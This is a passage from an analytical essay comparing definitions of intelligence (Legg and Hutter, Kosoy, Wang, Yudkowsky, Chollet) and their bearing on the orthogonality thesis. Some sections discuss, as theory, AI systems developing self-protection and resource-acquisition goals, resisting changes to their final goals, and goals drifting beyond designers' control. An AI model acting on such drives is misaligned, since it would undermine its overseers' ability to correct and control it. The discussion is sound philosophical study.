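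Others accept a single score but not these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in decisions, but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. Leike and Hutter's results give this objection some support, because the razor favours simple hypotheses, but which hypotheses count as simple depends on a choice of machine that the razor does not settle.

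These results are about agents that begin with no experience. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) expect a very powerful agent such as AIXI to score well on any machine if it can practise on sample problems first. They think the choice of machine matters more for limited agents, which include every agent that anyone could test. They also suggest choosing the machine deliberately. One that resembles the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments with short descriptions in terms of lists, and one that resembles Prolog would favour logical rules. A more complex machine might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that the weights would come closer to how often agents meet each kind of problem in the real world. The score would then be more useful to engineers, but it would no longer be universal.

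### Computing cost and computable versions

Universal intelligence doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one runs on a laptop and the other needs more memory than the solar system could hold. Leike and Hutter show that a program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's actions in an enormous table for long enough, then repeating a single action forever. This works because the total reward is limited, so rewards in the very distant future count for almost nothing.

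Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computing resources out of their definition of intelligence, because they considered it "superfluous, or wrong" to mention them. It is superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway. It is wrong, they argued, because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They also accepted that a giant lookup table would count as intelligent if it could solve a huge range of problems. Their formula does account for how much experience an agent needs, because slow learners miss out on reward.

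Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that neither AIXI nor the measure is a practical theory of AI, because neither accounts for limits on computing.

The score also cannot be calculated. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run, such as Leonid Levin's Kt complexity or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed prior. A short program that runs for a billion years would then no longer count as simple. The change makes the weights computable, but it counts only the environment's running time, so it does not limit how much computation an agent can use.

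José Hernández-Orallo used Kt complexity in his C-Test, which resembles part of an ordinary IQ test. One question asks for the next letter in a, d, g, j. The answer is m, and the pattern has a complexity of 9. The sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d is harder, with a complexity of 14, and continues with another d. The results were intuitively reasonable when people took the test. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that test takers only have to spot patterns, and their answers never affect what happens next.

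Legg and Veness built a test in which the agent does affect what happens next. They generate environments by writing random programs, one bit at a time. A particular 20-bit program is half as likely as a particular 19-bit one, so short programs get extra weight without the need to calculate K. The agent plays each environment for a fixed number of cycles, and its score, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, is its average reward. The reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language that normally has eight symbols. Some programs never finish, so Legg and Veness discard any that takes more than 1,000 steps in a single cycle, which leaves about 90% of them.

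Rewards in this test run from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determines whether to flip their signs. An action that earns 60 in one version of an environment earns −60 in the other. Legg and Veness added this bit so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

### Whose goal the score measures

The test pairs each environment with a version whose rewards are reversed. A very capable agent that ignores the rewards and cares only about some pattern in its observations will therefore score zero on average, like the agent that acts at random. Its observations are the same in both versions, so it acts the same way in both and its rewards cancel out.

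Universal intelligence has the same difficulty, though the result is less exact. In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent might receive a reward of 0 when it feels cold, 1 when warm, and 0.3 when hot. An agent that wants to be cold could learn how the heating works as quickly as AIXI would, turn it off, and receive no reward. Its low score would reflect its preference for the cold rather than a failure to understand the heating.

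Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that makes the same calculations but picks the actions with the lowest expected reward. It gets the lowest score of any agent, though scoring that low is exactly as hard as scoring as high as AIXI. Legg and Hutter seem to have had such agents in mind when they ranked a randomly acting agent last, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

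Bostrom's graph would have large empty regions if one axis measured universal intelligence. Agents that want reward, or something that reliably comes with it, could score at any level. An agent whose only final goal was to count sand would score near the bottom if counting sand earned no reward in most environments, however good it was at planning. The empty regions would exist only because of how the measure assigns scores, so they would not be evidence that a brilliant sand-counter is impossible. Anyone who uses Legg and Hutter's definition to discuss the orthogonality thesis therefore needs the informal version, and has to read "goals" as the agent's own.

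Legg and Hutter write that a more accurate framework would separate the goal system from the environment. The goal system would reward the agent according to the state of the world, much as a person's nervous system produces pain when she touches something hot. They did not want to give the agent complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum. For their purposes, it was enough to make the goal system part of the environment.

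This definition works well for an engineer who wants to know how good a system is at tasks that other people set, provided she can assume the system wants the reward. Without that assumption, a low score could mean that the system lacks ability or that it has other goals. A high score is better evidence of ability, but weak evidence of the system's final goals. The system may want the reward for its own sake, or it may expect good results to help it achieve a different goal, such as counting sand.

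### Scoring an agent by its own preferences

The online essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* starts from the premise that a paperclip maximiser shouldn't be called stupid for making few staples. Paperclip maximisers and staple maximisers would both need energy, though, and both would get better at harnessing it. The essay therefore proposes scoring agents on how well they achieve the instrumental goals that help with almost any final goal.

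This standard treats the paperclip and staple machines alike, but it is unfair to some other agents. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible would score badly however cleverly it pursued that goal. A very impatient agent would score lower than a patient one because it would spend less time gathering resources. The machine whose main goal is to leave the world as it would have been without the machine would also score badly, since it has good reason not to accumulate much. The essay calls its definition rough and acknowledges that some goals would make an agent more or less intelligent by this standard. One commenter objects that gathering resources makes sense only over several turns, whereas an agent can show intelligence in a single move.

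*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes measuring the computing capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying any goals. One component of the measure picks out answers that are correct relative to their context. A system that knew the right answers but deliberately gave wrong ones would presumably do badly on that component, so its goals could still affect its score. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) offers a broader definition, based on the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, and includes Legg and Hutter's as a special case. In that case, the concept is "behaviour that maximises expected reward in this environment", and the reward signal measures how close an agent comes to it. One could replace the reward signal with the agent's own preferences, but would first have to find out what they were.

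It is hard to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, because every agent is perfectly successful if we can freely choose which goals and beliefs to attribute to it. A stone at the bottom of a pond does exactly what it would do if it wanted to lie there. For any agent, we can define a goal that assigns a value of 1 to its actual behaviour and 0 to any other. We can also attribute to it a sensible goal and strange beliefs, for instance that any other behaviour leads to hell.

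The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that makes such explanations pay for themselves. She looks for a goal U and a set of initial beliefs ζ (zeta) that make sense of the agent's policy. She then asks how costly the cheapest policy would be that does at least as well by that goal, given those beliefs. Her cost C combines the length of a program with charges for the time and memory that it needs, both in use and in the preparation beforehand, which for an AI system would include training. Finally she subtracts the cost of describing the goal and the beliefs. An agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

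C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point, ζ₀, which favours environments that are simple to describe and run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal of counting sand takes 200 units to describe and ordinary beliefs about beaches take 100, while the simplest policy that counts sand as well as this agent does takes 1,000. The agent's goal-directed intelligence, g, is then at least 700. If we say instead that the agent wants to do whatever it does, the goal has to spell out the whole policy, which takes about 1,000 units and leaves nothing for g. The same happens if we say the agent fears hell for any departure from its policy. The stone scores close to zero under any explanation, because lying still takes only a very simple policy.

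Unlike universal intelligence, this measure can give the sand-counter and AIXI's twin sister credit for their skill. It also takes computation into account. A short program can play perfect chess by searching through every possible game, but the measure also counts that program's enormous running time. Kosoy argues that in a version that ignores time and memory, changing the reference machine shifts g by no more than a fixed amount. A close comparison could still go either way, as it did between A and B, but no choice of machine could raise the score for doing nothing by an arbitrarily large amount.

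Kosoy listed the difficulty of calculating g as an open problem. She also conjectured that a sufficiently high g would determine an agent's goal, meaning that any other goal that explained its behaviour equally well would recommend nearly the same actions. She later said that her formal statement of this conjecture was probably false, though a different version might hold. Until someone proves such a version, an engineer could find that a system is highly goal-directed and still be unsure what its goal is.

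*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal from the question of which goal it is, and addresses only the first. It describes an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that estimates from a system's behaviour whether it is an agent or "just a device". The method starts from the assumption that simpler goals are more probable.

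Some goals also give an agent little chance to show what it can do. If a brilliant planner's only goal is to sit still, its policy is as simple as the stone's, and Kosoy's measure gives it almost no credit. Legg and Hutter accept a similar consequence, because they think that intelligence an agent never applies would be unobservable and of no practical importance. An engineer has more reason for concern. One system may sit still because that is its only goal, while another sits still because the test gives it no chance to pursue its goal. A finite test shows only the behavior these systems share, even though their complete policies differ.

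## Intelligence as doing well with too little knowledge and time

Armstrong's third substitute for "intelligence" is the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. This takes account of limits on computing, which Legg and Hutter left out. He cites *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. Wang holds that an intelligent system does the best it can with too little knowledge, time and memory for the problems it faces. A system with enough of all three could follow a correct procedure to the end, and Wang would say that it was computing rather than using intelligence.

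### Finite, real-time and open systems

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The quoted phrase means that the system is finite, works in real time and is open to unexpected tasks.

A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, and Wang expects it to manage them itself, unlike an ordinary computer, which leaves the user to decide what to delete when the disk is full. A system works in real time if new tasks can arrive at any moment and every task has some time pressure, so even a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. An open system accepts any task or information it can read, even if the task is beyond its present skills or the information contradicts its beliefs.

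The dispatcher who chose between the coast road and the mountain road knew the odds on both and had time to do the sums. Under Wang's conditions, she might have to guess the odds from a few past trips, and a hospital might ask her to deliver a kind of cargo she had never handled while she was still calculating. She could not be sure of finding the best answer, but some ways of proceeding would still be more sensible than others. Wang uses the term "relative rationality" for doing the best that the available knowledge and resources allow.

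Wang uses "adaptation" to mean using past experience to predict the future and sharing limited resources among unlimited demands. He judges it by the experience the system had at the time, not by how things turn out. For example, a farmer who plants early after ten warm springs has adapted, even if a late frost kills the crop.

Wang argues that a system can solve a problem even though it lacked sufficient knowledge and resources for it, because the shortage exists when the system starts work, before it knows which steps will lead to a solution. He also accepts that many individual tasks are easy, but his assumption concerns the system's overall situation, in which it cannot rely on having a ready-made procedure.

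Wang treats intelligence as the opposite of a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability is often better, because it is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In a completely chaotic environment, neither instinct nor intelligence works. Intelligence is useful between these extremes, where the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

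### The cost of working out what to do

Suppose the dispatcher can make an exact plan, which is worth 100 and takes 10 minutes, or a rough plan, which is worth 80 and takes 1 minute. Each minute of delay reduces a plan's value by 5.

- Exact plan: 100 − 10 × 5 = 50
- Rough plan: 80 − 1 × 5 = 75

The rough plan is better by 25. If time didn't matter, the exact plan would be better, at 100 to 80. The two are equal when each minute subtracts about 2.2, so someone who knows only how good the finished plans are can't tell which one the dispatcher should make.

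Deciding between the plans takes time too. If she spends six minutes deciding and then makes the rough plan, she ends up with 45, less than if she had started the exact plan at once. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a similar difficulty for expected utility theory in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires the bettor to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she would have to compute the digit even if that cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes, and suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

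### Good enough, and the best program

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, objected to the economists' picture of a perfectly rational person who knows all her options, foresees their consequences and can calculate which is best. He wanted an account of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have in the environments where they live. His best-known proposal is satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficing dispatcher might want a plan that gives her at least 70 after subtracting for delay. She would take the rough plan, which gives her 75, and stop looking. She might miss a plan worth 95 that would give her 85 after the two minutes it takes to find, but she doesn't have to search for it.

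The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Simon's view among proposals to change the standard of rationality itself, rather than treating it as an account of how people fall short of perfect rationality. Wang agrees that the standard should change. He thinks logic and probability theory are the wrong standards for judging people who are short of time and knowledge, and he treats several well-known human "biases" as inevitable results of adapting under those conditions.

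Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's bounded optimality keeps the idea of a best choice but applies it to programs. As Wang describes it, a system is boundedly optimal if its behaviour is as successful as possible given the available information and computing resources. An engineer therefore looks for the best program her machine can run, even if that program sometimes makes a poor choice. Suppose half of the dispatcher's jobs are urgent, with a penalty of 5 for each minute of delay, and the other half carry no penalty. A program could always make the exact plan, always make the rough plan, or spend half a minute checking whether the job is urgent and then choose.

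| Program | Urgent job | Unhurried job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exact | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Always rough | 75 | 80 | 77.5 |
| Check, then choose | 72.5 | 100 | 86.25 |

The program that checks is the best of the three, although it does slightly worse on urgent jobs than the one that always makes the rough plan. If the check took five minutes on a slower machine, the checking program's average would fall to 75, and always making the rough plan would be best.

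Wang thinks Simon and Russell were heading in the right direction but did not go far enough. Limited resources can be enough for some tasks, so a system could satisfy Simon's description by accepting only tasks within its range. Wang's open system can't limit its tasks this way. He objects to Russell's approach because it selects a program from a given set, whereas he wants a system that builds a new way of handling each problem while working on it, under time pressure it can't predict. Such a system may handle the same job differently from one day to the next because its memory has changed. It has no fixed program for a job such as planning deliveries, so an engineer can't look up that program's average score.

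Simon's agent looks for an acceptable result with the abilities it has, while Russell and Subramanian's engineer looks for the program that gets the best results on a particular machine. Wang's system tries to make the best use of its experience, without aiming at an optimum that anyone could specify beforehand.

### Whether older models can be patched

AI researchers have developed methods for handling particular shortages. Some programs discard old data to save memory. Non-monotonic logics allow a system to withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives. Anytime algorithms keep improving an answer until someone stops them, so the dispatcher could use whatever plan was ready after a minute. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang objects that each method treats some resources as scarce and assumes the rest are sufficient.

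Researchers can defend this as the normal scientific practice of solving one problem at a time and combining the solutions later. Wang replies that the shortages are aspects of a single problem. The dispatcher's case suggests why they might be hard to separate. The old route records she should delete depend on which jobs will come in, and the time she should spend on a plan depends on how reliable the remaining records are and what other jobs are waiting. An anytime algorithm can improve her plan for one job without helping her decide whether to abandon that job for another.

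Wang also denies that a limited system necessarily becomes more like an ideal one as it gets more resources. If he is right, AIXI, which assumes unlimited computing power, is a poor guide to real systems. His claim is more plausible for open systems than for systems with a fixed set of tasks. In the planning example, if the jobs stay the same, a computer ten times faster would finish the exact plan in one minute and the rough plan in a tenth of a minute. The exact plan would then beat the rough one, 95 to 79.5, so the limited agent would do what the ideal agent does. But if the faster computer is also given more and harder jobs, it may be as short of time as before.

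Wang's reply to Legg and Hutter also depends on openness. They argued that it would be odd to deny that an enormously powerful computer is intelligent just because it has plenty of resources. Wang answers that if there is no limit on what people can ask of such a computer, some requests will exceed its resources. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility.

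These arguments show that an engineer has to deal with memory, time and missing knowledge together, but not that engineers have to abandon expected utility. In the planning example, subtracting a penalty for delay was enough to change the answer. Wang could point out that the example supplied the penalty, the values and the durations, which a real agent would have to find out. But a real agent might estimate them from experience and revise its estimates, which is still a form of expected utility reasoning.

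Wang's positive evidence for starting afresh comes from NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which he has been developing since the 1990s. The 2011 article claims that NARS shows the approach to be "feasible and promising". In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, he lists applications including medical diagnosis, shopping recommendations and a project with Cisco that used NARS alongside deep learning to detect unusual events in cities. These applications are evidence that researchers can put his ideas to use, but not that a patched version of an older model would have failed.

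### How Armstrong's wording differs from Wang's

Armstrong wrote "limited" where Wang wrote "insufficient", and Wang thinks the difference matters. Armstrong's phrase is closer to one Wang quotes from Russell and Eric Wefald, who linked intelligence to succeeding "as far as possible given one's limited computational and informational resources". A highly capable system that never learns could meet their standard, but Wang would not call it intelligent, because its abilities are fixed.

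Armstrong also requires success, while Wang counts a sensible attempt as intelligent even if it fails. Wang rejects defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve. If every solved problem counts, a program that sorts names is intelligent. If only problems that computers can't yet solve count, a problem stops counting once a computer solves it. Wang thinks the public is right to stop calling a task AI once a standard program can do it, because the task then no longer requires intelligence.

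The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper in 2020, some of which would bring his definition closer to Armstrong's. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) praises the definition but suggests giving more weight to success at tasks, partly because people do so when they call animals or human experts intelligent. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, describes Wang's paper as a thoughtful argument for a particular definition and its associated research project. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls the definition "highly compact". Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined intelligence rather than AI, and has offered only a theory of intelligence. A theory could be wrong, and a machine with fixed abilities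 that did everything we expect of an intelligent being would be evidence against this one. Wang could not dismiss such a machine by definition.

Wang himself says that no working definition is the correct one. He recommends judging definitions by how close they are to ordinary usage, how exact and simple they are, and whether they lead to fruitful research. He accepts that researchers will weigh these qualities differently. Someone who wants to know how a machine could affect the world has good reason to prefer Armstrong's emphasis on success, because a machine with fixed abilities may have as large an effect as one that learns.

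The choice also affects the idea of superintelligence. Wang thinks machines may well overtake people if intelligence is measured by how many problems a system can solve. He believes, however, that intelligence is a set of principles. On that view, a machine that follows them might solve more problems than we can, but we could still understand it because we would already understand the principles. He therefore sees no room for superintelligence as a level beyond human understanding. This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person can understand exactly how a chess program works and still be unable to predict its moves or beat it.

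### How goals drift in Wang's systems

In his course notes *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang expects a system that is short of knowledge and resources to have goals that conflict, compete and change. He complains that AI researchers usually describe a goal as certain, static and complete.

NARS shows how this can happen. A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. Users supply the original goals, and the system uses its beliefs to derive others from them. Suppose a delivery company gives the system the goal of punctual deliveries, and the system has learned that vans with full tanks are seldom late. It can then derive the goal of keeping the tanks full. This derived goal first raises the "desire-value" of full tanks, a measure of how desirable they are given all the goals the system has considered. The system starts to pursue full tanks only if that value is high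 enough, because pursuing them might interfere with something more important.

From then on, NARS treats keeping the tanks full as a goal like any other, and does not permanently track where it came from. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts this with an ordinary program, in which a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it. Suppose a fuel shortage causes long queues at the pumps. A dispatcher who remembered why she wanted full tanks would send the vans out half full, but a system that had lost track of the reason might keep them in the queue and make the parcels late. Wang calls this "goal alienation".

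He gives two reasons for not keeping the connection. First, remembering and checking it would use up scarce resources. If a system had 200 derived goals and needed six seconds to check each one, a full check would take 20 minutes. At a loss of 5 a minute, that would wipe out the exact plan's entire value of 100. Second, a derived goal may still be useful when its original purpose is dormant. Full tanks may help with tomorrow's deliveries even if there are none today.

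Wang thinks goal alienation happens in people too. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that become independent of the needs they once served. People play games and listen to music for pleasure, whatever purposes these activities originally had, and many successful scientists and athletes enjoy the work itself more than the rewards. Wang regards goal alienation as the source of much that we admire in people, and also as a problem for anyone who wants to control an AI system.

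Wang classifies goals by where they came from, whereas Bostrom and Armstrong classify them by what the agent wants them for. If the system keeps the tanks full only because it wrongly believes this still helps with punctuality, it is mistaken about means, and its final goal hasn't changed. If it wants full tanks whether or not they help, a goal that began as instrumental has become final.

### Whether final goals stay fixed

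As Armstrong noted, an agent that cooperates only as a means to something else should stop when cooperation no longer helps. On Wang's account, it might go on cooperating out of something like habit. Less welcome goals could persist in the same way. For example, an agent that began collecting resources to finish a task might continue after the task was done.

Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), applies this to arguments about AI safety. He criticises Yudkowsky for supposing that an AI could reliably keep the same goals while repeatedly modifying itself. Wang thinks that goals inevitably change as a system gains experience, and that no real system can know exactly what results its actions will have. He agrees with Omohundro that advanced systems will probably develop goals to protect themselves and acquire resources. But he points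 out that people have dangerous goals too, and usually limit how far they pursue them because they have other goals to consider. He proposes stopping such a goal from becoming dominant, rather than preventing it from forming.

Bostrom, by contrast, argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to their final goals, since their present goals are more likely to be achieved if their future selves still share them. But an agent with a reason to resist drift may still be unable to. In Wang's systems, drift happens without any decision to change the goal, because the system loses track of what the goal was for, and noticing this would take time and memory. A more capable agent could do more checking, though it would probably also have more derived goals to check.

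Wang goes further and says that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence altogether. He thinks a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with the original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. This overlooks intermediate options, such as a system that records why it adopted its most important goals and reviews those goals from time to time. NARS already gives more attention to higher-priority tasks, and such a review could be one of them. Wang's argument shows that a system with limited resources can't check everything, but not how much drift a careful designer would have to accept. One commenter on a forum post about the 2012 paper asked whether Wang meant that practical methods of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies, or that inconsistency was desirable. To support his claim that drift is inevitable, Wang needs to show that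 such methods must produce inconsistencies, but his examples from human life mostly support the idea that drift can sometimes be good.

Wang's account, the source of Armstrong's definition, therefore gives little support to the assumption that an intelligent system's final goals will stay fixed. It does support Armstrong's main point, because Wang describes intelligence as morally neutral: a system's values depend on its original goals and its experience, not on how intelligent it is. Armstrong can also accept that goals drift, since he treats the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents could exist and declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. But predictions of what an AI will do over many years usually depend on its final goal staying the same, and neither Armstrong's definition nor Wang's guarantees that it will.

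Because goals can drift, an engineer may need to check a system's goals more than once. Wang notes that a drifted goal still comes from an earlier goal and a belief, so the engineer can influence it through what the system learns as well as through the goals she gives it at the start. In the delivery company's case, she could make sure the system's experience includes days when vans with half-full tanks arrived on time.

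## Three meanings of efficiency

Armstrong's substitute "efficiency" is easy to misread because people use the word for different abilities. Suppose the van dispatcher hires ten vans to deliver ten parcels, and every parcel arrives on time. She has been effective, since she got what she wanted, but her accountant would call the day inefficient if two vans could have done the job. The person who trained her might care about something else, such as how many weeks of practice she needed before she could plan a day like that.

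Armstrong uses "efficiency" to mean effectiveness, an agent's ability to achieve its goals in general situations, however many resources it uses. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as results per unit of resource, or resource efficiency, and Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted his definition. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as skill gained per unit of experience, or learning efficiency. An agent can be high in one of these and low in another, so calling a machine "efficient" can mislead people about its effects, much as calling it "intelligent" can mislead them about its goals.

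### Measuring effectiveness in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky tries to put a number on effectiveness by asking how small a target an agent has hit. He ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, then counts those that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Dividing that count by the total gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimisation power is the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to that share:

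optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Each of the dispatcher's ten parcels can arrive on time or late, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. She wants as many parcels as possible to arrive on time.

- All ten on time: 1 pattern is at least as good, and 1,024 ÷ 1 = 1,024, which is 10 bits.
- Nine on time: 11 patterns are at least as good, and 1,024 ÷ 11 is about 93, which is about 6.5 bits.
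- None on time: all 1,024 patterns are at least as good, which is 0 bits.

Each extra bit halves the fraction of results that are at least as good as the one reached, so 20 bits means reaching the best 1 in 1,048,576. A saboteur who wants the parcels to be late would get 10 bits for the last result and 0 for the first, and an agent that wants to count sand can score as many bits as any other agent. The measure therefore suits the debate about goals better than Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores every agent by rewards from its environment.

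The result depends on how one counts the outcomes. Counting only the number of parcels on time gives 11 possible outcomes, from zero to ten, so the dispatcher's perfect day scores about 3.5 bits instead of 10. If nine parcels in ten arrive on time even when nobody plans the routes, and the parcels are independent, all ten arrive on time by luck on about 35% of days, and a perfect day scores only about 1.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this baseline explicit, as a set of probabilities for what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. An engineer has to choose a baseline before she can say how powerful a system is, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine.

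She also has to know what the agent wants. Yudkowsky would infer this from the agent's behaviour and, much like Kosoy, would require any guess about its preferences to shorten the description of what happens. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

Bits measure how rare a result is, which can differ from how hard it is to get. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, compared two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only all 0s and all 1s qualify, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must encode a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although almost anyone would find it harder to write a program that composes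 songs than one that prints zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the zeros look easy only because a person sees the pattern at once, and that an agent limited to trying strings at random would find them harder than the song. His reply is a fair defence of what he set out to measure, but it also means that an agent can score millions of bits without affecting anybody.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky added "efficient" to distinguish human engineering from natural selection, which also works across many domains but is much slower.

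### Dividing by resources

*Optimization*, which Yudkowsky posted a month earlier, contains the simplest version of this idea, which is to divide a system's optimisation power by the resources it used. Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind two agents that are equally able to get what they want, one of which needs far more computing time. Both have the same optimisation power, but the one that needs less computing time seems to act more intelligently.

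The division is less helpful when the agents achieve different amounts. Suppose a large system and a small one work on the same problem.

| System | Optimisation power | Resources used | Bits per unit | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 bits | 1,000 units | 0.02 | Best 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Small | 10 bits | 100 units | 0.1 | Best 1 in 1,024 |

The small system is five times as intelligent by this definition, yet the large one hit a target 1,024 times narrower.

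The small system's ratio of 0.1 does not show how it would perform with more resources, so it does not follow that the system could reach 100 bits with 1,000 units. Suppose it tries outcomes at random and keeps the best. It then needs about 1,024 tries to reach 10 bits and about a million to reach 20, so the extra 10 bits multiply the units it needs by 1,024. It would use 102,400 units to match the large system's 20 bits, about a hundred times what the large system uses. With a better method, it might need only 200.

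Random search also has a lower ratio the longer it runs. It averages about 0.01 bits per try in reaching 10 bits, but only about 0.00002 in reaching 20. Running such a program for longer on a faster computer would make it more capable but, on this definition, less intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He instead suggested a production function, which describes how a system's output depends on each of its inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that the ratio was "not a very good measure". One mind might get 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. There is also no fixed exchange rate between resources such as memory and processing time. Market prices would supply one, but he thought this only left the problem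 for whoever sets the prices to solve.

Yudkowsky still wanted to take resources into account somehow, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as a human engineer. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which an agent counts as more intelligent if it gets better results from the same resources. This ordering can't rank the large system against the small one until somebody runs them on equal resources.

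### Totals, ratios and effects

Suppose both systems are looking for a molecule that blocks a virus, and only one candidate in 500,000 does so. The large system will find one, since it reaches the best 1 in 1,048,576. Despite its better ratio, the small system reaches only the best 1 in 1,024. If it lands at random within that group, it has about 1 chance in 500 of finding a molecule that works.

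The ratio matters more when there are many small jobs. With 1,000 units, a company could run ten copies of the small system and have each plan a different van's deliveries, while the large system would produce a single superb plan. Ten copies would help much less in the search for the molecule, because together they would still have only about 1 chance in 50 of finding it. To predict an agent's effects, one therefore needs to know what it can achieve with the resources it will have. The ratio is useful for estimating how few resources others would need to run more copies of it.

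Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and political power, which help people reach unlikely goals too. The distinction matters for judging how clever someone is, since a dull heir may get more done than a brilliant person with no money. It matters less for predicting what will happen, because the heir's money will have its effects however clever he is.

Yudkowsky dropped efficiency when he turned to the dangers of AI. He wrote in *Optimization* that one needs only the notion of a "powerful optimization process" to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Natural selection is an example of power without efficiency. He called it stupid by human standards because it used a global ecosystem and billions of years, but it produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build.

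### Skill gained per unit of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) begins by criticizing AI researchers for judging systems by their skill at particular tasks. He argues that developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things. But a chess program's skill is better evidence of its programmers' intelligence than of its own.

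Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to its scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Scope is the range of tasks on which the system is judged. Priors are what it knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far it has to go beyond that practice. A driver who learns in Leeds and then copes with the traffic in Lagos has generalised further than one who stays in Leeds. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

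A delivery company might have to choose between two systems that start out knowing equally little about deliveries. After 50 days of practice, the quick learner delivers 90% of parcels on time and the slow learner 60%. After 5,000 days, the slow learner reaches 99%, while the quick learner has levelled off at 95%. Chollet would call the quick learner more intelligent based on the first 50 days. But if the company can simulate 5,000 days of deliveries over a weekend, it will choose the slow learner, which could then run the vans for years without learning anything more. The quick learner would be the better choice if the city changed its roads every month and nobody could simulate the new ones. Learning efficiency matters most to an agent's effects when experience is scarce, hard to gather or soon out of date, which is close to the situation Wang has in mind when he defines intelligence.

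Chollet's formal model separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" practises a task and generates a "skill program", which then faces new situations on its own. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is a trained network. He describes this separation as a conceptual device, since real systems often keep learning while they work. Still, it shows how a system can be powerful without learning efficiently. The trained network may play better than any human, even though it no longer learns and the algorithm needed an enormous number of games to produce it.

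Chollet also thinks that a measure of general intelligence must use humans as its frame of reference, because human tasks are the only broad range that anyone can yet assess. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he imagines the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon. Chollet's approach makes sense for comparing a machine fairly with a person, but it is less suitable for predicting a machine's effects, some of which may come from tasks that people can't do.

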